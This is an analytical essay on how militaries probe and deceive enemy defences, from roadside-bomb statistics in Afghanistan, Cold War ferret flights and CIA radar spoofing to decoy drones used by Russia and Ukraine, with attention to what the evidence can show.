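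In *Insurgent Learning* (2018), Trebbi, Weese and colleagues examined a much longer period, covering 94,679 bomb events in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. Of these, 36,681 were explosions, 43,420 were bombs that troops neutralised, and the rest were discoveries of stored weapons. After allowing for location and season, they found no fall in the share of bombs that exploded or in the share of explosions that caused Coalition casualties. Their estimates imply that a casualty rate of 30 per cent in 2006 would have been about 32.5 per cent in 2014, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

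They conclude that insurgents learned fast enough to cancel out the benefits of the new equipment. They think it unlikely that the equipment was useless from the start, because some of it clearly worked at first.

JIEDDO's best-known statistic, which seems to contradict them, is that each bomb caused more than one Coalition casualty in June 2003, while by the end of 2008 it took more than nine bombs to cause one. But this comparison starts three years earlier and counts bombs that never exploded, so the ratio would improve if insurgents simply used more bombs of poorer quality. The House committee found that JIEDDO's statistics did not accurately reflect its performance.

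### Varying routes and times

Soldiers on patrol are commonly advised to vary their routes and times, and Sonin and Wright's model supports this advice. If a government always protects the same targets, insurgents will attack the others, so the government should choose at random which targets to protect. Attacks were also more clustered in districts under surveillance, which suggests that insurgents benefited from learning routines. But none of these studies recorded how much individual units varied their movements, so they do not show how many casualties this prevented.

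Random choices make a patrol harder to predict, but insurgents can still see it leave. In the model, insurgents gather information after the government has chosen, and they benefit from that information.

The number of roads also limits how much a convoy gains by varying its route. Suppose a convoy picks one of three roads at random each day, and one of them has a bomb that nobody finds. The convoy has a one in three chance of taking that road on the first day, but an 87 per cent chance of taking it at least once in five days. Varying the route therefore mainly gives troops more time to find the bomb, but they have to search three roads instead of one. Where there is only one road, the convoy can vary only its timing, and even that is difficult if troops at a base are waiting for fuel.

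Troops could leave the roads altogether, but War on the Rocks describes vehicles driving through farmers' fields and foot patrols slowed by sweeping the ground with metal detectors. Soldiers whose task was to protect the population travelled fast in massive armoured vehicles, becoming safer partly by doing less of their job, as the missile crews had done by keeping their radars off.

Attackers could also move. In Baghdad, two weeks after a cordon-and-search operation, explosions were more likely about 2 km away. Braithwaite and Johnson suggest that some operations may have displaced attacks instead of preventing them. Avoiding a dangerous road might have the same effect.

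### What campaign records can show

Incident records have a great advantage over accounts of famous ambushes because they include failed attacks. The records from Afghanistan cover the 43,420 bombs that troops neutralised as well as those that exploded. Researchers can use such data to find trends that a few cases would not show, and to test an organisation's claims about its own success.

Trebbi and colleagues found that the overall casualty rate per explosion in Afghanistan rose mainly because attacks shifted from Coalition troops to more vulnerable Afghan units. The rise does not by itself show that bombs were becoming deadlier. About 75 per cent of explosions against Afghan army units without Coalition support caused casualties, compared with about 50 per cent against units with it. Support probably helped, but the supported units may also have had safer missions.

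The records also depend on what soldiers saw and reported. Braithwaite and Johnson doubt that this seriously distorts their results, since troops had strong reasons to report bombs. But the records omit bombs that nobody found and surveillance that nobody noticed.

The most important figure missing for judging patrol routes is the number of patrols. RAF Bomber Command could calculate a loss rate because it knew how many aircraft it had sent on each raid. The studies of Iraq and Afghanistan include counts of explosions but not of journeys along each road, so a road with ten times as many explosions might be ten times as dangerous or might carry ten times as many patrols.

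JIEDDO itself attributes the decline in Iraq to its own work, extra American troops, stronger Iraqi forces, a ceasefire by the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr, and the Sunni groups that turned against al-Qaeda. Because these changes overlapped, national totals cannot show how much each contributed, just as missile counts over Vietnam could not separate the effects of jamming pods and anti-radiation missiles.

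Trebbi and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened in Afghanistan without the new equipment. They assumed that Coalition casualty rates would have risen as the Afghan police's did, because police equipment changed little. They estimated that the spending, at least $80 billion, prevented 849 attacks that would have caused casualties. They call this conjecture, since the police differed from Coalition troops in many other ways. Detailed records of which units received which equipment, and when, would allow a much better test. Trebbi and colleagues spent more than two years trying to get these records declassified, but they were too sensitive to release.

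## Ferret flights and decoys that made radars reveal themselves

Insurgents in Afghanistan left fake bombs on roads, possibly to see how troops would react. The United States had been running much larger tests of this kind since 1947, mostly against Soviet air defences. It flew aircraft along the border to find the radars, made false aircraft appear on them to measure their sensitivity, and later sent drones into range of Soviet-built missiles to record their signals. It also built decoys to provoke similar reactions in war.

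### Listening along the Soviet border

A ferret was an aircraft that carried receivers near or over hostile territory to record radar signals. Farquhar's *Need to Know* describes the first ferret version of the B-29 bomber, which its crew named Sitting Duck. Technicians removed its guns, built a listening station in the rear cabin and put extra fuel in the bomb bay. Six of the 13 crew members worked the receivers. Three searched for radar signals and measured their characteristics, and three took bearings so the navigators could plot each radar's position.

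Between 11 June and 21 August 1947 the aircraft flew nine sorties along the coasts of eastern Siberia, where American planners knew of no radars. The crew found a scattered chain of early-warning radars in the south and none along the Arctic coast, which supported the American plan to send long-range bombers over the pole. But detecting no signal was weaker evidence than detecting one, because a radar might not be transmitting when the aircraft passed. For example, if a station transmitted during only one pass in five, an aircraft that passed it five times would miss it about a third of the time.

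It is unclear how often ferrets provoked radars into transmitting and how often they picked up signals that were already being sent. MiGFlug's *The Cold War's Secret Casualties*, an article on a commercial aviation site, says crews might edge towards Soviet airspace to make radars switch on. The 1947 flight plans did include a short V-shaped turn into the Gulf of Anadyr. On one sortie the wind carried the aircraft about 50 miles inland, and it flew back out at a ground speed of 20 knots. Headquarters later banned flights within 15 miles of Soviet territory. An early-warning radar on normal watch would have been transmitting anyway, so provocation mattered more for the radars that guided guns, missiles and fighters.

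In January 1948, Soviet diplomats complained that an American aircraft had flown for seven miles along the Siberian coast, two miles from the shore. The US Air Force could not establish whether this was true, but the complaint showed that Soviet radar could track ferrets along the border.

### From recordings to bomber routes

By about 1960 the CIA wanted precise measurements of Soviet radars as well as their positions. In *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, Poteat (2014) recalls working on these measurements as a CIA engineer. His team put laboratory instruments into a C-97 transport that flew through the air corridors to Berlin, within range of Soviet radars in East Germany. They measured how much power each radar transmitted and where its beam reached. They also had a photograph of one antenna standing on a brick base, so they asked CIA officers to steal a brick from the factory that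 had made the bricks, which would let them work out the antenna's size.

The measurements showed that Soviet radars covered low altitudes far better than analysts had estimated. Strategic Air Command (SAC) quickly changed its war plans so that its bombers would fly in much lower. The CIA sent the results to companies that designed jammers. Bernard (2009), in *Electronic Intelligence (ELINT) at NSA*, adds that SAC used its own RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft to probe Soviet defences and soon equipped all its B-52s with radar warning receivers based on the findings.

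One RB-47 flight was much closer to a controlled experiment than the flights of 1947. American analysts wanted to know whether a new Soviet early-warning radar, the Tall King, could measure an aircraft's height. Over the Sea of Japan, the RB-47 suddenly descended 5,000 feet and climbed back. A National Security Agency (NSA) station listening nearby heard the Soviets report the change. This proved that the defences could track an aircraft's height, but it was weaker evidence about the Tall King, because a separate height-finding radar could have supplied the same report.

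Some intelligence could be gathered without provoking the radars. Poteat's colleagues pointed a 60-foot antenna in New Jersey at the moon and picked up Tall King signals reflected from it. As the earth and moon moved, the team plotted the stations one by one and found that the radars covered most of the Soviet Union. Sitting Duck had found the gap in the Arctic well over a decade earlier, and SAC could not safely plan as if it were still there.

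### Losses and the risk of escalation

Peterson's *Maybe You Had to Be There*, an NSA history based on intercepted Soviet communications, counts 13 American reconnaissance aircraft that Soviet forces shot down between 1950 and 1964. The first was a Navy Privateer with a crew of ten, which Soviet fighters destroyed over the Baltic on 8 April 1950. The Soviets said the two sides had exchanged fire, but the only weapon on board was an officer's pistol. According to NSA's *Dedication and Sacrifice*, 64 of the 152 American cryptologists who lost their lives during the Cold War were on aerial reconnaissance missions.

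On 2 September 1958 a C-130 collecting radio communications crossed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia, where fighters shot it down and killed all 17 people on board. Goodfellow Air Force Base's *Peeling the onion layers*, a review of a book on these flights, repeats the claim that the Soviets lured the plane over the border with a beacon that imitated a Turkish one. Peterson thinks the crew probably crossed by accident. The intercepts show that fighters took off 13 minutes before the C-130 reached the border, which would fit either an ambush or an ordinary patrol sent to watch it. If the beacon story is true, the defenders exploited the crew's trust in navigation aids.

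The US Air Force then stopped its airborne communications-intercept flights and reviewed whether they were worth the risk. It found that they collected far more than ground stations could, and resumed them that October.

Staying outside the border did not guarantee safety. On 1 July 1960, two months after a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane, a Soviet fighter shot down an RB-47 over the Barents Sea. Four of its six crew died, and the Soviets imprisoned the other two for nearly seven months. The Soviet government said the aircraft had crossed the border. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, said it had been over neutral waters and that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had congratulated the men responsible.

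By mid-1963 the United States had a worldwide system for warning its reconnaissance crews when intercepted Soviet communications suggested danger. After that, Soviet fire killed nobody on a reconnaissance flight, although fighters shot down an RB-66 that strayed into East Germany in March 1964. Its compass had failed, and it flew towards a Soviet exercise minutes before a demonstration of simulated nuclear strikes for senior officers. In intercepted conversations, the Soviet commanders sounded close to panic. The United States then required crews to turn back when warned. This gave the Soviets a fixed response to exploit, and the warning system's planners had already worried that they might send false warnings to scare flights away.

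Peterson suggests that the flights may have helped prevent a war by giving both sides an outlet for limited violence. The record shows only that none of the 13 shootdowns led to war. In the RB-66 incident, an unplanned intrusion could easily have looked deliberate.

### Ghost aircraft off Cuba

The CIA could not tell from a radar's power how faint an echo its crew could detect. It needed to know this for Oxcart, a fast, high-flying reconnaissance aircraft that it hoped would go undetected by Soviet radars. Poteat's solution was Project Palladium, which put false aircraft on the screens of Soviet-built radars.

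As Poteat explains in *Engineering in the CIA*, the equipment received a radar's signal, delayed it and sent it back. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, with each microsecond representing 150 metres, so changing the delay smoothly made the ghost appear to move. To imitate an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second, the operator had to shorten the delay by about 1.7 microseconds every second. The strength of the returned signal controlled how large the ghost looked. Because the team had already measured the radar's power, they could imitate anything from a stealth aircraft to a heavy bomber.

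The team also had to find out which ghosts the radar crews noticed. It found that it could listen to some of the radio links on which the Soviets reported what they were tracking, so an NSA team joined every operation. The size of the smallest ghost the Soviets reported depended on both the radar's sensitivity and its operators' skill. The method could not separate the two, but only their combined effect mattered for Oxcart.

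During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the CIA used Palladium to test the radar of the SA-2 missile. A destroyer stayed below the horizon of the radars near Havana, with only its antenna in their view, and created a false radar image of a fighter flying towards Cuba. The plan was for the early-warning radar to track the false fighter, and for the missile crews to switch on their own radars in case they had to shoot. A submarine would then surface in Havana Bay and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the false fighter's path.

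A metal sphere reflects radar equally in every direction. If it is much wider than the radar's wavelength, its radar cross-section is the area of a disc of the same width, or about 0.8 square metres for a sphere one metre across. The smallest sphere the crews reported would show the smallest aircraft they could track.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost, and the operator kept it just ahead of them. When a pilot radioed that he could see the intruder and was about to fire, the team switched the ghost off. Poteat tells this as a funny story, but it also shows a weakness in the method. The pilot reported seeing an aircraft that did not exist, perhaps because he saw something else or because his controllers had told him to expect it. The radar operators could have made similar mistakes about a faint ghost. The spheres were a better test in this respect because nobody in Cuba had reason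 to expect them.

Poteat says the team got the answers they were looking for, but he gives no figures. They concluded that Soviet radars would detect Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon. Poteat was judging his own project, but this conclusion is fairly credible because it was bad news for an aircraft his agency was developing. The measurements also set targets for later stealth aircraft, and Poteat says the F-117 was the first to meet them.

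False echoes could be dangerous even when nobody had planned them. In August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them, and the White House asked Poteat whether someone could have deceived the destroyers' radar as he had deceived the Soviets'. He asked about the weather and the boats' movements, but got no answers before President Johnson ordered the bombing of North Vietnam. Poteat later concluded that there had been no boats that night and that storms and rough seas had produced false echoes.

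### The drones of 1966

Ferrets and Palladium could not capture the signals of a missile in flight. *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, a CIA article by Soohoo, describes the two signals that mattered most for countering the SA-2. One came from the proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead near the target. A jammer that imitated the right echo could make the warhead explode too early. The other came from the missile's radio beacon, which American aircraft later jammed over North Vietnam.

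In peacetime these signals were very hard to collect, because crews rarely fired missiles and tested each one only about twice a year. During a test, the missile might leak a few thousandths of a watt for several seconds. Soohoo describes an automatic receiver that could monitor for this leak day and night from 12 miles away.

North Vietnamese crews were firing SA-2 missiles regularly, so the US Air Force used Ryan 147E drones as bait, each fitted with a device that made it look larger on radar. Receivers on board were meant to record the SA-2's signals, including the one from its fuse, and relay them to a crewed aircraft before the missile destroyed the drone. The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* recounts that earlier flights failed because the electronics overheated, although one drone photographed a missile just before it exploded.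 The Air Force sent the last drone home for repairs, then flew it over North Vietnam on 13 February 1966, when it relayed the fuse signal to an EB-66 electronic warfare aircraft.

Weapons and Warfare says instead that the drone captured the command signal from a Fan Song E, the newest radar for the SA-2. The drone may well have picked up more than one signal, but the radar was probably not a Fan Song E. Soohoo, writing during the war, says that the North Vietnamese had older versions and that only the Soviet Union and a few allied countries had the newest. The drone flight therefore left the CIA with the problem his automatic receiver was meant to solve.

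The drone test avoided a common weakness of peacetime probes. The missile crew believed they were shooting at a real aircraft, so they had no reason to hold anything back. But the Air Force could use this method only because it was already at war.

### Quail and the radar operators

While the CIA was using transmitters to create false radar targets, SAC was buying flying decoys called Quails, small jets that a B-52 released from its bomb bay as it approached Soviet defences. Air Force Magazine's *Quail* (2003) gives the decoy's length as 13 feet and its wingspan as 5.5 feet, compared with the bomber's 185 feet. The Quail could carry a radar repeater, which returned a stronger echo than such a small aircraft would normally produce, and a burner in its tail imitated the bomber's heat. It flew at about the same speed and height as a B-52. According to the blog Reborn Technology (2008), ground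 crews programmed it before the mission. It could fly for nearly an hour and change direction twice.

SAC hoped that Soviet controllers, unable to tell the decoys from the bombers, would send fighters and missiles after both. It had 492 Quail decoys at the peak in 1963. That year the Air Force modified them to fly at low level, because controllers could have told high-flying decoys from bombers coming in low. The modification used a barometric switch to keep the Quail from hitting the ground, but the switch relied on air pressure, which indicates height above sea level, so it could not detect rising terrain.

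The Air Force tested Quail against its own radar operators in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the operators correctly identified the B-52s 21 times out of 23. Pima Air & Space Museum's *McDonnell ADM-20C Quail* says they identified the Quail 21 times. Either way, operators guessing between two equally likely answers would have done so well only about once in 30,000 tries. The result does not show exactly what would have happened over the Soviet Union, where operators would have used different radars and faced jamming and many more targets.

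The test confirmed SAC's existing doubts about the decoy. In 1971 its commander had told the Air Force's chief of staff that Quail was "only slightly better than nothing". Better radars had made it easier to tell the decoy from a real bomber. New missiles also let bombers attack from further away, so they had less need to fly among the defences behind a decoy. Quail left service in 1978.

### The first nights over Iraq

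Later decoys had a more limited purpose. Israel used Samson decoys in 1982 to make Syrian crews transmit and fire at a moment that suited the attackers. The US Navy's tactical air-launched decoy (TALD), a close relative of the Samson, was a small glider that could return an echo like an attack aircraft's or scatter chaff. Its height and speed at release limited its range, so the Navy later developed a version with a small jet engine. According to HistoryNet (2020), Lieutenant Jeffrey Greer was one of the pilots who used TALDs to bait Iraqi defences on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War.

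The US Air Force instead converted 44 BQM-74Cs, jet-powered Navy target drones, into ground-launched decoys. According to Arms Control Wonk (2015), the launch unit flew to Saudi Arabia in great secrecy with 40 drones and 26 trucks. According to dstorm.eu, crews successfully launched 37 of the 38 decoys planned for the opening attack, mostly in groups of three, to divert attention from the second wave of attacks. The drones flew more than 500 km at 630 km/h for about 48 minutes, and those that reached Baghdad circled for up to 20 minutes more. Iraqi fighters intercepted only one group of three.

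The long circling gave Iraqi crews time to notice the drones and switch on their radars, and gave the attackers time to fire at those radars. Van Geffen (2021) confirms that one aim was to help the Wild Weasels find targets. According to dstorm.eu, the Iraqis did search for the drones, and coalition aircraft immediately destroyed the radars. This probably overstates the destruction, because anti-radiation missiles over Vietnam and Serbia silenced far more radars than they demonstrably hit.

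The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C* credits the drones with significantly reducing coalition losses. They may have, but the opening attack also included stealth aircraft, cruise missiles, jamming and hundreds of anti-radiation missiles. Lambeth's count of Iraqi radar emissions does not separate out those the decoys provoked, and there was no similar night without decoys to compare it with.

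The Iraqis' later behaviour is clearer. Arms Control Wonk quotes a contemporary *Aviation Week* report that, after the damage of the first few days, crews fired missiles without turning on their radars. Decoys that imitated an aircraft's echo could do little against these crews, but the unguided missiles were also much less likely to hit anything.

### MALD over Ukraine

The American miniature air-launched decoy, or MALD, has the range that TALD lacked. It resembles a small cruise missile and weighs about 300 pounds. The War Zone's *Wreck Of Miniature Air Launched Decoy Appears In Eastern Ukraine* gives its range as nearly 600 miles and says crews can program it to follow a winding route or circle over an area. It can copy the radar echoes and flight paths of different aircraft and weapons. Forces News' *Images suggest Ukraine has used aircraft-imitating missile to confuse Russian defences*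 says it is meant to make air defences switch on, reveal their positions and perhaps run out of missiles.

The first wreckage of a MALD in Ukraine appeared in Luhansk in May 2023, although nobody had announced a delivery. The Aviationist (2023) identified it as an ADM-160B, an older version that lacks the datalink of the ADM-160C the United States now uses. Some versions of MALD can also jam radars. More wreckage turned up in the Kherson region that December. The War Zone's *ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy Spotted On Ukrainian MiG-29* describes a photograph of the fighter carrying two decoys. benborges.xyz's *Ukraine integrates U.S.-made ADM-160 MALD decoys on Su-27s* (2025) reports that an official Ukrainian video shows two on a Su-27.

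There is no serious doubt that Ukraine has used MALD. The first wreck appeared just as Ukraine began firing British Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which fits reports that the decoys help those missiles get past Russian air defences. But a wreck does not show whether Russian crews fired at the decoy or it ran out of fuel. Measuring the decoys' effect would require comparing Storm Shadow attacks with and without them, and neither side has published such figures. Russia has used far more decoy drones, and these have left much more evidence.

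### Peacetime answers and wartime behaviour

The great advantage of a deliberate test is that the attacker chooses what the defender will respond to, so the cause of a response is easier to identify than it usually is in battle. When the RB-47 dropped 5,000 feet and the Soviets reported the change, there was little doubt that the descent had caused the report.

A response can still be hard to interpret, even for experts. When an RB-47 disappeared off Kamchatka in April 1955, NSA analysts noted that Soviet fighter pilots had said nothing about an attack, that their units had not raised their alert, and that a Soviet radar station was still searching for the aircraft an hour later. The analysts reasonably decided that they could not blame the Soviets, but Russian officials confirmed decades later that Soviet forces had shot it down. Soviet radar appeared to follow the RB-47 shot down in 1960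 for at least 20 minutes after the attack, so the NSA suggested that the aircraft had not been critically damaged. In fact, its crew had baled out, and it may have flown on without them.

Defenders can also save some radar frequencies or modes for war, and border flights will not reveal them if the crews follow orders. North Vietnamese crews achieved a similar surprise in 1967 by shifting the frequency of some radars. Goldberg (1968), in *Quality Elint*, reported that measurement was becoming harder as radars began operating in more complex ways. An intruder may force defenders to use their best equipment to follow it, but they can let it go if they decide that it is only collecting signals.

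False answers are probably rarer than silence, because the defender must recognise the test and prepare a convincing reply. The alleged Armenian beacon would be the boldest example, but the evidence for it is weak.

Probes reveal the physical limits of equipment more reliably than they predict what people will do. A radar that can detect a small sphere in peacetime can do so in war, unless jamming or damage prevents it. Whether its crew will switch it on depends on orders and fear, which can change overnight. Iraqi crews turned on their radars when the decoys arrived in January 1991, but within a few days many were firing without radar.

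## Drones and decoys against air defences in Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has used decoys against Ukraine on a larger scale than any earlier air force attempted. On the night of 31 October 2026 it launched 433 drones, a mix of armed Shaheds and cheaper Gerbera and Parodiya decoys. By morning Ukraine had brought down 371, and more than 40 were still in the air, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026).

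Russia may use decoys to locate radars and launchers, make crews use up their interceptors, distract them from more dangerous targets, or find gaps for later missiles. Reports often merge these purposes by saying that the decoys "overwhelm" or "confuse" the defence. One drone can serve all four, but each requires different evidence to establish. Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to report high interception rates and to hide what its crews fired.

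### From target drones to the Gerbera

In March 2022, *Eniks E95M* (coolbert, 2022), a blog post, relayed a report from the pro-Russian website South Front that Russia was using target drones as decoys. The E95M was built to train air defence crews by imitating aircraft and cruise missiles, so the report is plausible, but the source is weak. Any effect of the decoys would also be hard to separate from the effects of jamming and missile strikes in the same days. Galamison and Petersen link Russia's success in the first week to Ukrainian missile sites that were easy to map and whose crews had done little to protect them. Such sites would have been vulnerable even if Russia had not used decoys.

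That autumn Russia began launching Shaheds, Iranian-designed propeller drones that fly to a target and explode. *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, reports that Russia planned in late 2022 to mix them with unarmed copies. Its source was an unnamed person familiar with Russian drone production. A Russian factory began making the decoys in 2024 and was soon turning out about 40 a day, compared with 10 armed drones. Workers sometimes attached a silver-painted foam ball to make a drone look larger on radar. One Ukrainian soldier shot down a drone stuffed with rags and foam, and said his unit could tell what a drone carried only after it fell.

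Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia deploys cheap drones to locate Ukraine's air defences* (2024) describes two new types of drone made of materials such as foam plastic and plywood. One had a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card, so it could send pictures back over Ukraine's phone network. The other carried little or no explosive and served as a decoy. A Ukrainian intelligence official put their cost at as little as $10,000. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives a cost of $2,000 to $3,000 for a Gerbera, the best-known decoy, and $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. At those prices, one Shahed costs about as much as 20 Gerberas.

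### Locating radars and launchers

Proving that decoys help Russia find air defences would require a camera recovered from a wreck and a later strike on a position that the drone had filmed. The cameras certainly exist. The official told Reuters that the drones were looking for mobile teams and their machine guns, and Associated Press describes a decoy that sends back the location of air defences in its last moments. Neither report gives an example of a battery that Russia destroyed in this way. Gun teams can move soon after firing, so the pictures are more useful for finding radars and heavy launchers, or for learning where crews usually wait.

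The links that carry the drones' pictures have improved. Russia used SpaceX's Starlink satellite terminals on some drones until the company blocked unauthorised terminals in February 2026. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia then turned to mesh radios. Ground stations near the front or the borders with Russia and Belarus send a signal that each drone passes to the next, so an operator can steer a drone far beyond the range of a single radio.

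Footage that Russia released on 29 September 2026 shows one of these drones hitting a business centre in Kyiv. A second drone circled nearly 3 km above, filming the strike and relaying the signal, so live video reached Russia despite the city's many jammers. The footage is evidence that Russia can observe defences this way, but because the target was an office building, it is not evidence that Russia did so during this strike.

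### Using up interceptors

The Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, quoted by the Associated Press, said decoys were meant to make Ukraine waste ammunition before the armed drones arrived. The difference in price makes this attractive. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* compares a $5 million Patriot missile with a $100,000 Shahed, and a Gerbera costs far less than a Shahed.

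A record of what crews fired at decoys, and what they then lacked when missiles came, would show whether decoys deplete air defences, but Ukraine has good reason not to publish one. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that fighter aircraft were short of air-to-air missiles. However, those aircraft were engaging jet-powered attack drones, not decoys.

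Ballistic missiles alone could explain the shortage of Patriot interceptors. Russia launched 123 of these missiles in July 2026, according to *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026), and firing two interceptors at each would have taken 246 Patriots. There is good evidence that Russia intended to exhaust the defences, but the number of expensive missiles Ukraine fired at decoys is unknown.

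### Distracting the crews

A decoy can also distract crews who have plenty of ammunition. Radar and radio recordings might show a crew turning towards a decoy while an armed drone passed through the area the crew had left, but the public evidence is mostly about what Russia intends.

The clearest case is Russia's use of fake missiles on drones. In late 2025 Ukrainians saw a Shahed carrying a real R-60, an air-to-air missile. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia later fitted some drones with mock-ups. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thought the aim was to frighten pilots and attract interceptor crews, because every unit would want to destroy such an important target. This was his inference, but a fake missile has few other uses.

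### Mixed raids and gaps in the defence

Russia often sends missiles with its drones. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* counts 810 drones and 13 missiles on 7 September 2025, and 653 drones and 52 missiles on 30 October. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that missiles often followed close behind the drones, when the defences were exhausted.

Ukrinform's *Russia stockpiled missiles in September for new large-scale strikes on Ukraine* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Russia saved up missiles in September 2025 to fire them together with large numbers of drones. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* puts more weight on supply, describing tactics that depended on what Russia had available. A country that makes missiles slowly might fire them in batches for either reason.

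Mixed raids are therefore evidence of saturation, but only weak evidence that drones search for gaps. Better evidence would be missiles taking a route soon after drones had got through on it. In April 2026 the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which helps to publish Welsch's monitor, noted that Russia was increasingly sending drones through Belarus. This might mean that Russia had found a poorly defended route, but it may also have chosen the route because of the radio relay stations along that border.

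July 2026 was a rough test of how much Russia's missiles depended on drones. Welsch reports that Russia launched 15 per cent fewer drones than in June but three times as many cruise missiles (253, up from 82). The big raids included significantly fewer drones, yet Ukraine's interception rates fell to 68 per cent for cruise missiles and 28 per cent for ballistic missiles. The shortage of interceptors probably mattered more than any gaps the drones had exposed, and Russia had also steepened the ballistic missiles' final approach. But more of the drones were now fast, jet-powered models, so a smaller number may have kept the defenders just as busy.

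### When some decoys carry warheads

By November 2026 Russia had enlarged the Gerbera into an attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, says the Gerbera-2 carries a 25 kg warhead and can fly 1,200 km (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). The usual Shahed warhead weighs 50 kg. HUR based its description on recovered wreckage, which is good evidence of the drone's design but not of how many Russia has built. One Gerbera-2 with a warhead turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in September.

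Defenders can't safely ignore decoys if even a few are armed. Suppose a raid includes 200 Gerberas and the defenders can recognise every one. If none is armed, they can let all 200 pass and save their ammunition. If one in ten has a 25 kg warhead, letting them pass means accepting 20 explosions.

More generally, a drone is worth shooting down if

p × D > C

where p is the chance that it is armed, D is the damage an armed one would do, and C is the cost of stopping it. If a shot costs $5,000 and an armed drone would do $500,000 of damage (both invented figures), the defenders should fire once more than 1 per cent of the drones are armed. Russia can therefore make every Gerbera worth a shot by arming a small number. A few real R-60s gave the mock-ups their value in the same way.

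Before the Gerbera-2, defenders could rarely ignore decoys. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told Associated Press in 2024 that each drone was "just a point on the radar", with a speed, direction and height. Some early decoys also carried small charges, and any with a camera was worth destroying for that reason alone. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* adds that Russia has used Gerberas to carry small attack drones. The Gerbera-2 mainly removes an advantage Ukraine could have gained by identifying decoys better, for example through an interceptor drone's camera. But it costs Russia more than earlier versions because it needs a larger fuel tank, better electronics and explosives.

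### Raid sizes and interception rates

Decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia launched in late 2024, according to the Associated Press, and about 40 per cent in October 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 3,065 attack drones among the 5,131 launched that month, so the remainder was again 40 per cent. For April 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gives 4,335 out of 6,583, and the remaining 34 per cent may include other attack drones as well as decoys.

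The table's October 2025 launch figure comes from CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West*, and the interception rate for that month comes from Unmanned Airspace. The November 2026 figures come from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) and cover only night raids. The April interception rate is calculated from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's figure of 722 drones not intercepted.

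| Period | Drones launched | Share of decoys | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | about 40% | 80% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% | not given |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | up to 34% | 89% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | not given | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | not given | 86.8% |
| October 2026 | over 8,740 | not given | not given |
| November 2026, nights | 6,421 | probably low | 82.3% |

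The October 2026 total combines the figures Ihnat announced on 2 November for jet-powered drones (more than 4,000) and propeller-driven ones (4,740). Owl Insight counted about 5,980 drones at night that month, so the last two rows do not show a fall. The largest raid it recorded in November had 707 drones and the smallest had 96. Owl Insight estimates that few were decoys, which conflicts with a Russian plan, reported by Frontliner, to build about 50,000 decoys and 60,000 attack drones in 2026.

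Most of the drones that get through are now jet-powered. In the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jet drones, or 77.4 per cent, and stopped 91 per cent of the others, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). That left 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). On 6 December Drapatyi put the interception rate for jet drones at 80 per cent or more, up from about 55 per cent in September. He put the rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 per cent, higher than the 91 per cent reported for non-jet drones in the November week.

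Decoys make all these percentages harder to interpret. If a raid has 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, and the defenders stop 80, anywhere from none to all of the 20 that get through could be armed. In the worst case, a third of the armed drones get through despite an interception rate of 80 per cent. Hits on the ground are a better measure. The Associated Press found that less than 6 per cent of drones hit a discernible target in the second half of 2024. Since more than half of the drones were unarmed, the rate for armed drones could have been 12 per cent or higher.

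### Ukraine's replies

In 2022, after Russia used jamming and decoys against Ukrainian radars, crews switched many of them off and moved them. Crews still switch radars off briefly when anti-radiation missiles approach. A battery with its radar off needs warning from other sensors. UNITED24 Media describes a Swedish-supplied Saab 340 aircraft whose radar, from a height of 6,000 metres, can track targets 300 to 400 km away, and ground radars with ranges of up to 100 km. Simpler sensors supplement these, including microphones that listen for engines. Microphones give off no signal for a drone to find, and a silver-painted ball does not affect them, though a decoy with an engine like a Shahed's would still sound like one.

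Sound also takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km. A propeller drone at 200 km/h moves about 800 metres in that time, but a jet at 600 km/h moves nearly 2.5 km. Microphones can still give a general warning of a jet, but a gun crew needs a more recent position.

Mobile teams with machine guns are a cheap way to shoot down cheap drones, and they can move before Russia uses a decoy's pictures to attack them. Russia responded by flying its drones higher. Reuters reported drones at 1,000 metres, beyond the reach of machine guns, and a Ukrainian soldier told Associated Press that many flew at 2,000 to 3,000 metres before descending near their targets. The guns therefore work best close to the sites they protect.

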